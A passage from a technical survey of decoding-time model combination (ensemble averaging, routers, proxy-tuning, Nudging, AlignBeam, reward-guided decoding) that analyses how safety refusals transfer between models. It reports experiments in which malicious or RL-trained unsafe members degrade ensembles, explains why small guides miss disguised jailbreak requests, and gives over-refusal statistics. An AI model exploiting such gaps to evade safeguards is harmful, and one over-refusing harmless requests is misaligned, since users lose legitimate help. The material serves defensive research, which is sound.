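| NLGraph (reasoning) | 39.8 | 46.4 | 44.8 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-redux (knowledge) | 61.3 | 28.2 | 27.2 | 29.1 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 58.0 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 49.4 | 51.1 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 93.6 | 82.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 79.3 |
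| DS-1000 (coding) | 80.3 | 18.6 | 16.8 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 22.4 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 58.0 | 46.4 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 56.4 | 41.2 | 52.4 |

Averaging held up well against malicious members. Its mean score over the ten tests was 48.7 without one and 50.0 with either kind. On CocoNot, the test that comes closest to measuring refusal of harmful requests, its score fell by 1.6 points with one kind and 4.5 with the other. With 1,000 questions, a 4.5-point drop is about two standard errors, which is near the limit of what chance could explain. On their own, the two malicious models scored only 6.0 and 4.0 on this test.

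A router that sent each whole question to one model did much worse than averaging. Its CocoNot score fell from 61.3 to between 16.8 and 30.2, depending on the kind of malicious model. This fits the bound on whole-answer mixtures. Choosing one model per answer is safe when every member is safe, but it offers little protection when one member is very unsafe and the router keeps picking it. Averaging can turn two safe models into an unsafe system, but a benign majority can also steer the text back toward safety at every token. Averaging scored 45 to 48 on CocoNot, while picking one of the six models at random for each answer would have scored about 42, assuming the benign models scored about 50 each.

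Yang and colleagues attribute the robustness to each model's small share in the result. The sampling settings may also have helped. The software used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a cut-off that keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. Suppose five benign models each give one token a probability of 100%, and the malicious model gives 100% to another. An equally weighted average gives the first token 83% and the second 17%. If the settings apply to that average, the temperature changes these to 91% and 9%, and the cut-off then removes the malicious model's token. Sampling without these settings would leave a one-in-six chance of picking that token at every such step.

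It isn't clear, though, whether Yang and colleagues' numbers came from averaging logits or probabilities. They describe averaging logits, but they took their implementations from *MoCo*, whose "Logit Fusion" method averages next-token probabilities. They also report a weight of one third for every model, which doesn't add up to one in a pool of five or six. The choice of rule matters for their explanation because a model with one sixth of the weight can add at most one sixth to any token's probability under probability averaging, but logit averaging has no such cap.

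Some of the robustness also means little, because the benign combinations were already doing badly. On DS-1000, a test of data-science coding, Qwen alone scored 80.3, the benign average scored 18.6, and the benign contrastive combination scored 0, which a malicious member couldn't lower. On MMLU-redux, a four-option test, both benign combinations scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. All the models share a tokenizer, so mismatched vocabularies can't be the cause. An integrator who saw only the comparison with and without the malicious model might conclude that averaging is reliable, even though it performed badly on these tests without any attack.

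The contrastive results are more erratic. Adding a malicious model raised the SafetyBench score from 44.0 to as high as 69.9 and cut the maths score from 56.5 to as low as 22.0. A safety gain is plausible when the malicious model ranks last, because the method then pushes the output away from it. The fall in maths is harder to explain, because the RL attacker by itself scored 34.8 on that test, slightly better than the original Qwen model.

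### Removing bad members before they contribute

Yang and colleagues also tested defences, but only for systems that route whole questions or exchange finished messages. In the more successful kind, each model first answers alone, an outside supervisor scores the answers, and the system disables the lowest-scoring models before the rest collaborate. The supervisor was either an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model acting as a judge or a Skywork reward model, which is trained to score the quality of answers.

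These are the CocoNot scores for the two routers with the RL attacker in the pool:

| Router | Benign pool | With attacker | Qwen judge added | Reward model added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as router | 56.8 | 36.8 | 57.5 | 54.1 |
| Graph neural network as router | 61.3 | 18.4 | 48.5 | 46.0 |

Across all the tests, the defences recovered an average of 95.3% of the original performance, including a weaker kind in which the members check one another. On CocoNot the figure was about 89%, and in the worst case about 75%. The reward model's task was also easier than it would be outside the laboratory, because it appears to be the same reward model whose reversed scores were used to train the RL attacker. The attacker had therefore learned to give the answers that this reward model rates lowest.

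Yang and colleagues acknowledge that whether such a defence works for token-level mixing is an open question. When every token comes from a blend, the members don't produce separate answers for a supervisor to score. An integrator could have each member answer alone before mixing them, which would probably catch a model that scores 4.0 on CocoNot. It wouldn't catch the two models in the constructed case, because both would refuse when tested alone and so pass. To catch them, the integrator would have to test the combination itself.

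The main limitation of these experiments is that they tested averaging only on copies of a single model. Yang and colleagues also tested five models from four developers (Alibaba, Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and Mistral), and a malicious member lowered the score in five of eight settings. But that check covered only one router and one form of debate, on grade-school maths. Copies of one model are likely to agree on most next tokens and so to outweigh a malicious member, whereas models from different developers may refuse in different words. If five benign members each opened a refusal with a different token, and the malicious one opened with "Sure", all six tokens would have the same one-sixth share of the average.

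## Steering one model with the difference between two others

Proxy-tuning takes only the change that tuning made to a small model and applies it to a larger one, whereas averaging and routing draw on everything a member model has learned. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method for people who want a large model to behave as if tuned but can't afford to train it or have no access to its weights.

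### The arithmetic

Three models run at every step: a large untuned model, a small tuned model, and the same small model before its tuning. For each token $v$, the software takes the large model's logit, adds the small tuned model's and subtracts the small untuned model's:

$$s(v) = s_{\text{large}}(v) + \alpha \left[ s_{\text{tuned}}(v) - s_{\text{untuned}}(v) \right]$$

Generation then continues as usual, with all three models taking the longer text as input. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering and equals 1 in plain proxy-tuning.

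The formula comes from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, who also gave an equivalent version in probabilities. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so

$$P(v) \propto p_{\text{large}}(v) \left( \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{untuned}}(v)} \right)^{\alpha}$$

The method multiplies each token's probability under the large model by a ratio, then rescales the results to add up to one. The ratio is above 1 for tokens that tuning made more likely and below 1 for those it made less likely.

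The subtraction keeps the small model's ignorance out of the result. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model understands that the question asks for a place but doesn't know which one. The large untuned model knows the facts but might answer with a year. With invented numbers:

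| Candidate | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 60% | 50% | 2% | 0.04 | 3% |
| Paris | 30% | 25% | 49% | 1.96 | 73% |
| Boston | 10% | 25% | 49% | 1.96 | 24% |

The ratio of the two small models' probabilities is the same for "Paris" and "Boston", so the choice between them depends on the large model's knowledge.

### Early results on toxicity and truthfulness

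Liu, Sap and colleagues used the formula to make GPT-2 less toxic. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic online comments and another on toxic ones, then steered the original with the difference between them at $\alpha = 2$. When GPT-2 alone continued each harmless prompt 25 times, at least one continuation was toxic for 52% of prompts. Steering reduced this to about 13%. A toxic model trained on only about 650 comments was enough to reduce toxicity substantially. They also used the same pair to steer the smallest version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which at the time returned the 100 most likely tokens with their probabilities. This reduced GPT-3's rate from 52% to 11%.

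Proxy-tuning applied the idea to whole chat models. Liu, Han and colleagues steered Meta's untuned Llama 2 models, at 13 and 70 billion parameters, with the difference between the 7-billion chat model and its untuned version. The toxicity test gave each model a list of hateful statements, which it was supposed not to continue. The truthfulness test asked misleading questions and scored the answers for being true and for being informative. All figures are percentages:

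| Model | Toxic | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B untuned | 70.4 | 56.9 | 90.7 |
| 13B steered | 0.1 | 90.5 | 91.4 |
| 13B tuned directly by Meta | 0.0 | 87.3 | 93.0 |
| 70B untuned | 67.4 | 60.0 | 93.6 |
| 70B steered | 0.0 | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| 70B tuned directly by Meta | 0.0 | 85.8 | 93.8 |

So a small model's safety training can carry over almost completely to a model ten times its size, at least on this test. But all the models came from one developer's model family and are now several generations old. The small chat model also scored 0.0% on toxicity by itself, so the test was easy for any model with Meta's chat training. Declining to continue a list of insults is easier than recognising a disguised harmful request. Some of the gain in truthfulness may come from answering less. As the researchers raised $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2, truthfulness kept rising, while informativeness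 peaked at 0.4. They suggest that strong steering makes the model more likely to decline to answer.

### A shift of 5 logits

Suppose a large untuned model complies with a harmful request with probability 0.90 and refuses with probability 0.10. Its odds of complying are 9 to 1. The small untuned model would comply with probability 0.80, and the small tuned model with probability 0.026. Tuning has therefore moved the small model by 5 logits towards refusal, which divides the odds of complying by $e^5$, or about 148. Applied to the large model, the shift gives

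$$\frac{0.90}{0.10} \times e^{-5} \approx 0.061, \qquad P(\text{comply}) = \frac{0.061}{1.061} \approx 0.06$$

A model that would have complied nine times out of ten now does so about once in seventeen.

The result depends as much on the large model as on the pair. If the large model had complied with probability 0.9999, the same shift would have left it complying 98.5% of the time. And if the small tuned model doesn't recognise a request as harmful, perhaps because the wording is too indirect, its logits hardly differ from those of its untuned version, so the shift is close to zero and the large model complies at its original rate of 90%. This seems to be the main weakness of small-to-large steering as a safeguard, because it relies on the small model to recognise difficult harmful requests that the large model is able to answer. The toxicity results don't measure how often this recognition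 fails, because their prompts were openly hateful.

The shift also has no upper limit, because it depends on the ratio of the two small models' probabilities, which can be arbitrarily large. Averaging probabilities, by contrast, limits each model's influence to its weight. In another experiment, Liu, Han and colleagues tuned a small model on maths solutions that end with four hash signs and the answer. When they used it to steer large models that had never trained on this format, more than 99.7% of the large models' solutions followed it.

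The ratio can be large even when both small models give a token a very low probability. Suppose the large model gives a token 1%, the small tuned model gives it 0.1% and the small untuned model gives it 0.0001%. The ratio is 1,000, and the token ends up with a probability of about 91%, although none of the three models gave it more than 1%. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a closely related problem in which a model estimates rare tokens poorly, so the ratios can become extremely large and make bad text more likely. They tried setting the ratio to 1 for tokens to which the small tuned model gave a low probability. At the mildest setting, this reduced factual errors per answer only slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289, and at the stricter settings errors rose to about 0.35.

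The *DExperts* method limits steering more strictly. It first discards every token outside the set that makes up the top 90% of the large model's probability, so steering can't restore a token to which the large model gave a very low probability, even if that token would begin a refusal. If the large model gives "Sure" a 95% probability as the first word, the filter removes every other token, including "Sorry", and steering can't change the outcome. An integrator therefore has to choose between letting the pair override the large model completely and letting the large model sometimes block the pair's refusals.

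For these reasons, proxy-tuning doesn't guarantee that the output follows any member's safety policy. The pair also brings its own developer's choices about what to refuse, even if the large model's developer would disagree with them. The same arithmetic can weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them, and Liu, Sap and colleagues acknowledged that any method of this kind carries a risk of dual use.

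### Steering across developers

The original method needs all three models to share a vocabulary, so they usually come from one developer. Liu, Han and colleagues once worked around this by using two small models based on Meta's Llama 2 to steer OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They had trained one of the two further on recent news articles, and steering raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about recent events from 54.2% to 56.5%. But OpenAI's API returned only the five most likely tokens and couldn't continue a partly written reply, so the test was limited to multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter.

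Hayase and colleagues converted models from two developers to predict bytes, then steered one model's complete answers with the difference between two others. The steered model was Meta's untuned Llama 3.1 8B. The other two were OLMo 2 1B Instruct and its untuned version, both from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The tuned model received each question in its own chat template, and the two untuned models received it in a plain question-and-answer format.

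| Test | Llama 3.1 8B untuned | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Llama steered by the OLMo pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The combination clearly beat both the large model and the small tuned one on maths and knowledge, but only matched the small one on following instructions. This suggests that how the combination answered came from Ai2's tuning, and much of the substance came from Meta's larger model.

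Tuning that transfers the habit of answering questions might well transfer refusals too, since the arithmetic is the same, but Hayase and colleagues didn't measure safety in their three tests. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) did measure how refusals transfer between model families, but it mixes in a safety-trained model's own logits instead of the difference between two models' logits. Meta's safety training would be absent in any case, because Meta applies it to the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 and the experiment used the untuned version. A user who learned that the system ran on Llama 3.1 might expect Meta's refusals and get an approximation of Ai2's.

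### What stronger steering costs

If a moderate shift leaves some harmful answers, the integrator can raise $\alpha$. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how far this works in a pilot study of contrastive steering, a method similar to proxy-tuning but simpler, with two models instead of three. They took the logits of the main model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and subtracted $\alpha$ times the logits of an "uncensored" version of the same model, which they had also prompted to be unsafe.

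As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to full strength at 1, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. But the quality score on responses that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to nearly 0.

A likely reason is that at $\alpha = 1$, the formula uses only the difference between the two models. If both give "Paris" 90% and "banana" 0.001%, both words have a difference of zero, so the software treats them as equally good. The subtraction removes the harmful tendencies, but also the grammar and knowledge that the models share. *Contrastive Decoding (2022)*, which introduced the two-model version to improve ordinary writing, avoids this by first discarding every token that is implausible under the stronger model. The formula in the *CARE* pilot has no such filter.

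Proxy-tuning should degrade less, because what the small models share cancels out and the large model's own logits stay in the sum. The *DExperts* results support this. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower (better) when another model assigns the text a higher probability. GPT-2 alone scored 25.5. Steering it with the difference between a non-toxic and a toxic model raised this to 32.4, while subtracting only a toxic model, with GPT-2 itself in place of the non-toxic one, raised it to 52.0. *CARE*'s collapse therefore doesn't imply that proxy-tuning would collapse too, though some loss seems likely at high strengths. The contrastive combination in *Among Us*, which gave erratic scores, also subtracts one whole model from another.

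Even two-model steering doesn't always ruin the text. In *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a single model with two system prompts, one trained to encourage refusals and the other compliance, and subtracted a multiple of the compliance prompt's logits from the refusal prompt's. The average safety score across seven open models rose from 0.61 to 0.96 on a set of harmful questions, and they report almost no loss of general ability. Most of the gain came from weakly protected models. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which started at 0.96, rose only to 0.99.

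Steering only when necessary also reduces the loss of quality. In the full *CARE* system, a separate guard model checks the text during generation. The software holds back the latest 40 tokens, and if the guard flags them, it replaces them with new text generated with steering. At $\alpha = 1$, harmful responses fell to 4.57%, and overall quality was 49.6, compared with 0.01 for constant steering. The 4.57% figure may be too low, because the same classifier appears to have triggered the corrections and judged the final responses.

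Over-refusal is a separate problem, which a fluency score wouldn't measure. If the small tuned model misclassifies a harmless question as harmful and shifts the logits by 5 towards refusal, a large model that would have answered 90% of the time answers only 6% of the time. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, argue that no fixed shift can solve this, because a shift towards refusal adds wrong refusals and a shift towards answering removes correct ones. For Llama 3 8B, an earlier method that always shifts towards answering cut refusals of harmless questions from 33% to 20%, but also cut refusals of malicious ones from 99% to 92%.

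Their own method decides whether to strengthen or weaken a refusal at each of the first few tokens. It runs the model with and without the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" and compares the two distributions. If the model already leans towards the same refusal without the prompt, the method strengthens the refusal. Otherwise, it weakens it. The refusal rate fell to 17% on harmless questions and stayed at 99% on malicious ones. The comparison used one model with two prompts, so it is unclear whether the same test would work with a pair of models from another developer.

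### Who shaped the output

In proxy-tuning, the software never draws a token from the small tuned model's own distribution. It would be easy to conclude that the large model wrote the text and its developer's policy governed it. The worked example points the other way. Each model's contribution is a number of logits for or against complying, and the numbers simply add up:

| Model | Would comply alone | Logits towards complying |
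|---|---|---|
| Large, untuned | 90% | +2.2 |
| Small, tuned | 2.6% | −3.6 |
| Small, untuned (subtracted) | 80% | −1.4 |
| Combination | 6% | −2.8 |

The large model would almost certainly have complied without the pair, so the pair caused the refusal. The table also shows why it makes sense to count the pair as one contributor. The small untuned model would usually comply by itself, but here it makes refusal more likely because the software subtracts it. The subtraction serves only to cancel out the knowledge and tendencies that the small tuned model had before tuning.

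The pair also influences some parts of a reply more than others. On the truthfulness test, Liu, Han and colleagues found that steering most raised the probability of openings such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide", and phrases such as "is a common myth". In maths answers, steering changed the probabilities more than twice as much where the model set up a calculation as where it stated the result. So the pair mostly influences how the reply approaches the question, including whether it refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that a refusal's opening words strongly determine what follows, so this influence can settle the whole reply.

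Mitchell and colleagues compared the combination with the small tuned model. The two distributions were nearly the same for most tokens, and a few tokens accounted for most of the difference. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the large model's influence showed mainly in the number. This similarity let them use speculative decoding, in which the small tuned model drafts tokens and the full combination checks them, making sampling about 2.5 times as fast. The small model proposes most of the words the user reads in the fast version and none in the slow one. Responsibility can hardly depend on which version the integrator installed, so asking which model "wrote" a token is the wrong test for this kind of system. It is more useful to ask how the text would have changed without the pair of models whose difference steers the large one.

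Tracing a harmful answer to one model doesn't settle who is to blame. Suppose the steered model gives such an answer because the small tuned model failed to recognise a harmful request that was phrased indirectly. The small model's developer may have tested it only on its own, where this failure did little harm because the model knew too little to answer well. The large model's developer may have released the untuned version with a warning that it had no safety training. Even if both licences allow the combination, neither developer tested it.

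The integrator chooses the pair of models, the steering strength and any filter, and can change them without retraining anything. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one small Llama 2 model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then steered with a weighted blend of the differences the two tunings produced. Shifting the weight from one difference to the other smoothly traded helpfulness against harmlessness. The developers' training therefore sets the range of available trade-offs, from which the integrator chooses the one the user gets.

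## Guiding a model with another developer's safety-trained model

Proxy-tuning needs both a tuned and an untuned version of a small model, because it uses only the difference between them. A safety-trained anchor model guides the main model more directly, through its own probabilities, so it needs no untuned version. The anchor can also come from another developer. Ideally, it supplies the refusals that the main model lacks, while the main model writes most of the text. How well this works depends on when the software consults the anchor and what the main model writes afterwards.

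### Inserting words where the main model is unsure

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) introduced Nudging, an early method of this kind. They compared untuned models with their aligned versions and found that the untuned models tended to be uncertain where the two differed most. The untuned model's most likely token had a probability below 50% at only 11% of all positions, but those positions included over 80% of these differences.

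The main model writes while the probability of its most likely token stays above a threshold, usually 30% or 40%. When it falls below the threshold, a small aligned model supplies one word and the main model resumes. The software inserts whole words because main models tended to turn the token "Sure" into "Surely". About 10% of the final tokens come from the small model.

Guiding one developer's model with another's worked, at least for maths. Google's untuned Gemma-2-27b solved 6.7% of grade-school maths problems alone and Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat solved 25.5%, but the Google model guided by the Meta model solved 65.3%. Fei and colleagues measured safety only within single model families, where GPT-4o rated the guided models about as safe as large aligned ones. They use "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions.

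The method has a gap as a safeguard because the aligned model contributes words only when the main model is uncertain. If the main model would open a harmful answer with "Sure" at 90% probability, the aligned model contributes nothing. Untuned models are often uncertain about how to begin a reply, which may explain the good safety results, but a model fine-tuned to answer everything may not be. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), who developed AlignBeam, similarly object that Nudging relies on the main model having some safety tendency of its own, which specialised fine-tuning can remove.

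### Switching modes when the models disagree

In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) treat disagreement between a small safety-trained model and the larger model it guides as a warning sign. The small model is TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to stop a harmful answer even after it has begun. It works with chat models that share its vocabulary, such as Meta's Llama 2.

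TinyLlama drafts three tokens at a time, and the software checks them against a blend of the two models' distributions. After every seven tokens of output, it calculates the match ratio, which is the share of those tokens that TinyLlama drafted and the blend accepted. The ratio determines the mode for the next seven:

- A high ratio suggests a harmless request. The software then considers mainly tokens that both models rank highly, and gives TinyLlama 30% of the weight. If the large model's favourites are missing from that shared list, it uses the large model's own list.
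- A low ratio suggests that the large model is complying where TinyLlama would refuse. The software then considers any token in either model's top ten and gives TinyLlama 80% of the weight, so a refusal can win even if the large model ranks it low.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by starting each reply with 20 tokens of a harmful answer. Llama 2 13B continued with a harmful answer in 32.4% of cases on its own and in 5.5% with guidance. On Llama 2 7B, wrong refusals of harmless prompts barely rose, from 20.0% to 20.8%. Generation also became faster, as in ordinary speculative decoding.

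The main loss was in maths, where the 13B model's score fell from 32.3 to 26.5. A calculation that TinyLlama gets wrong lowers the match ratio even when nothing dangerous is involved, and may trigger the mode in which the weaker model has most of the weight. This probably explains part of the loss.

### How AlignBeam blends the models

AlignBeam removes the need for a shared vocabulary and uses an anchor straight off the shelf, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At each guided step, the software takes the anchor's 50 likeliest tokens, converts each to text and splits that text with the main model's tokenizer. If the result is a single token $v$, it gets the score

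$$f(v) = \alpha \, p_{\text{anchor}}(v) + (1-\alpha) \, p_{\text{main}}(v)$$

where $\alpha$ is the anchor's weight, normally 0.5. The software then rescales the scores to add up to one. With invented numbers for a harmful request:

| First token | Main model | Anchor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Sure | 60% | 1% | 30.5% |
| Sorry | 2% | 20% | 11% |

This is probability averaging, except that the shortlist comes only from the anchor. If "Sure" weren't among the anchor's 50 most likely tokens, it would be excluded however high a probability the main model gave it. This would happen even if the anchor's weight, $\alpha$, were zero.

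The system writes a reply in three phases:

1. Priming. Both models read the request, and the three tokens with the highest scores become the openings of three candidate replies. In the example these are "I", "Sure" and "Sorry".
2. Mixed decoding. The software extends each candidate by five more tokens, always taking the one with the highest score. That makes six guided tokens by default.
3. Continuation. The main model finishes all three candidates alone. A judge model then rates each for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system returns the safest.

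The judge is the same Qwen model as the anchor, so one developer's model both shapes the openings and selects the final candidate. Most of the safety effect seems to come from the blending, though. When Chawla and colleagues removed the judge for Llama 3.1 8B and returned the highest-scoring candidate instead, refusals of harmful requests stayed the same or rose slightly on most tests.

Tokenizer differences can still make the anchor less effective. When the main model and the anchor came from different families, about 12% of the anchor's tokens split into several pieces, and the default version discards them. A variant that keeps the first piece, as UniTE does, raised refusals by DeepSeek's maths model on one test from 80.6% to 93.8%, so some of the discarded tokens had evidently been useful for refusing.

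### Large gains on blunt requests, small ones on disguised requests

The five main models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two are specialists built on Meta's Llama 3, for medicine and finance. The other three are an untuned Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's maths model and an untuned Qwen3, which comes from the same developer as the anchor. AdvBench and HarmBench contain mostly direct harmful requests. WildJailbreak disguises them in longer, several-sentence framings. The table shows the percentage of replies containing a refusal phrase, without and with AlignBeam:

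| Main model | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 17.5 → 94.4 | 15.0 → 79.6 | 13.3 → 19.7 |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2 → 91.7 | 16.8 → 78.4 | 14.1 → 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6 → 94.8 | 23.4 → 79.6 | 42.7 → 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2 → 80.6 | 12.6 → 63.5 | 11.5 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untuned | 91.9 → 95.8 | 61.7 → 80.8 | 16.1 → 20.9 |
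| Average | 38.1 → 91.5 | 25.9 → 76.4 | 19.5 → 21.0 |

A program counted these refusals by searching for 22 phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". When separate judge models assessed whether each reply was harmful, the gains on direct requests were smaller but still large. The average share of harmless replies rose from 66.5% to 97.2% on AdvBench and from 54.2% to 89.2% on HarmBench. The gains were smaller partly because untuned models sometimes answer with incoherent text, which a judge counts as harmless even though it isn't a refusal.

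Most of the increase in refusals comes from mixing very few tokens. In a separate run with more weight on the anchor, untuned Llama refused 92.7% of AdvBench prompts with three mixed steps and 97.3% with twenty. This fits Qi, Panda and colleagues' finding that safety training acts mainly on the opening words of a response.

Not all of the gain comes from the anchor's safety training. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the anchor with its untuned version, Llama still refused 69.4% of AdvBench requests. They attribute this to the selection among candidate replies. Another possible reason is that "untuned" Qwen models already refuse many harmful requests. Qwen3-8B-Base refused 91.9% of the AdvBench requests on its own.

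On disguised requests the average gain was only 1.5 points. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to such attacks placing the harm after the guided opening. That may be part of the reason, but the maths model had 20 guided tokens instead of six and still gained only 3.5 points. It seems at least as likely that a 3-billion-parameter anchor often fails to recognise the disguised request, which is also the main weakness of steering a large model with a pair of small models. Meta's own safety training did much better on disguised requests. Judge models scored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 62.2 on WildJailbreak, against 30.1 for the untuned version with AlignBeam. On AdvBench the two were nearly equal, at 99.8 and 98.3.

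The finance model's refusal rate on WildJailbreak fell from 42.7% to 33.2%. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the unguided model often complied while adding warnings that contained a listed phrase, and that the guided model refused in words outside the list. They write that the judge's score confirms the model became safer, but in their results that score also fell, from 43.2 to 41.4. A drop that small could be chance, but it gives no sign of an improvement.

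### Refusing first and complying afterwards

When the anchor guided only the first six tokens, the maths model's response sometimes began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway. The maths model generated the rest of the response alone, and its training had included no examples of what should follow a refusal.

Six tokens may be too few to establish a refusal. A standard refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." takes about 12 tokens. After six, the text may have reached only "I'm sorry, but I", and the main model, which supplies the rest, could continue with "will try to help".

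Chawla and colleagues therefore raised the number of guided tokens to 20 for this model. This gives the anchor more tokens in which to complete the refusal. It may also let the anchor end the reply, because the software treats a candidate as finished if either model produces an end-of-text token during the guided steps. The longer guidance made the failure much rarer but didn't eliminate it.

The result qualifies the evidence from Qi, Panda and colleagues that an untuned model usually refuses when given the opening of a refusal. A model tuned to solve whatever problem it receives may be harder to stop this way. An integrator therefore can't choose the length of guidance from the anchor alone, and has to test each main model.

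Counting refusal phrases hides this failure, because a reply that says "sorry" and then explains how to commit the crime counts as a refusal. A simple remedy would be to end the reply as soon as a refusal is complete. AlignBeam partly does this by limiting how much more the main model can write (26 tokens by default) if the guided opening contains a standard refusal phrase.

### Inherited over-refusal

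AlignBeam also made models refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, refusals by untuned Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.6% to 40.0%, but these figures can't serve as over-refusal rates because they appear to cover all 450 prompts, of which 250 are harmless but sound dangerous and 200 are harmful. A 40.0% rate would be 180 refusals, which could in principle all be correct.

The result also varies for unclear reasons. Three runs with different random seeds gave 40.0%, 40.0% and 45.6%, but another experiment in the same paper with the same listed settings gave 24.4%.

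Tests containing only harmless prompts give a better idea of how much guidance increases wrong refusals. Guidance raised the same Llama model's refusals from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 855 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and from 10% to 26% on a smaller set of 100. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the main model, refusals rose from 8.2% to 30.2% on OR-Bench-Hard, so using a larger main model did not correct the anchor's mistakes.

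A different anchor did make a difference. With an untuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen as the main model, Chawla and colleagues compared two safety-trained Qwen anchors:

| Refusals | 0.5B anchor | 7B anchor |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful) | 70.7% | 94.6% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 62.8% | 41.1% |

The small anchor missed more harmful requests and blocked more harmless ones. Changing its weight can't fix this, because the anchor doesn't reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

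Reported accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on both maths and medical questions. However, the researchers measured this with a more permissive prompt for the anchor, a single candidate reply and no judge, whereas the main safety results used a safety prompt and three candidates. So the paper doesn't show that one setting gives both the high refusal rates and the negligible loss of accuracy. The setting used for the safety results also made generation about five to seven times slower.

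### Guiding with scores instead of words

The guide doesn't have to write text. In reward-guided decoding, a reward model scores how good the reply would be with each candidate token added, and the software shifts the main model's probabilities accordingly. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use separate scorers for helpfulness, $r$, and harm, $c$. The chance of choosing token $v$ becomes

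$$P(v) \propto p_{\text{main}}(v) \, e^{w \, [r(v) - \lambda c(v)]}$$

where $w$ is the strength of the guidance and $\lambda$ is the price put on harm. Suppose a model would comply with a harmful request 90% of the time, and the scorers rate complying at 1 for helpfulness and 4 for harm, and refusing at 0 for both. With $w = 1$ and no price on harm, guidance raises compliance to 96%. At $\lambda = 0.6$ it falls to 69%, and at $\lambda = 2$ to under 1%.

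Chittepu and colleagues calibrate $\lambda$ instead of guessing it. They sample replies to a small set of prompts and look for the value that keeps the average harm score within a chosen limit. The theory behind this applies to complete replies, so the result is only a reasonable rule of thumb for token-by-token guidance.

Their experiments used 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, with scorers trained for the study. In the Llama results, every token-level method made replies less harmful but also less helpful than the unguided model's, according to separate reward and cost models. Generating several complete replies and choosing the best gave a better balance. Token-level methods did worse partly because a scorer trained on finished answers can't reliably score half a sentence. The strongest token-level method used a scorer trained to predict the quality of the finished reply from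 a partial one.

A classifier can also accept or reject tokens outright. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), the main model proposes a token, and a classifier estimates how likely a reply continuing from it is to end up safe. If the estimate is too low, the software draws another token. This classifier reads the main model's internal states, so somebody has to train it for that model, and an integrator couldn't use one from another developer's product as is.

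Off-the-shelf guard models, which classify finished text, are easier to borrow. They catch more direct attacks than AlignBeam but also block more harmless requests. On untuned Llama 3.1 8B, filtering replies with Meta's LlamaGuard led to refusal rates of 98.2% on HarmBench and 34.6% on OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 79.6% and 22.3% for AlignBeam. In *SafeSpec* (2026), pairing Qwen3-32B with a much smaller Qwen guard and a fixed refusal message led to 22% over-refusal on XSTest.

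*FreoStream* (2026) points out that a guard can block an exchange even when the model would have given a safe and helpful answer. The guard's policy then overrides the model's, but a guard can't make a model answer a question that the model refuses. An anchor can push the output towards either a refusal or an answer, because it contributes words of its own.

### Whose policy the user meets

During the guided tokens, the reply mostly follows the anchor's policy, often in the anchor's style. When Chawla and colleagues replaced Alibaba's anchor with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the judge rated 99.6% of AdvBench replies harmless, but the phrase search identified only 7.1% as refusals because Meta's model declines in different words.

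The integrator also shapes that policy. In the main experiments, the anchor received a two-line safety prompt, and the refusal rate on HarmBench was 80.2% with the prompt and 66.5% without it. When someone blames Alibaba for a refusal, or for a missing one, the cause may be the integrator's prompt.

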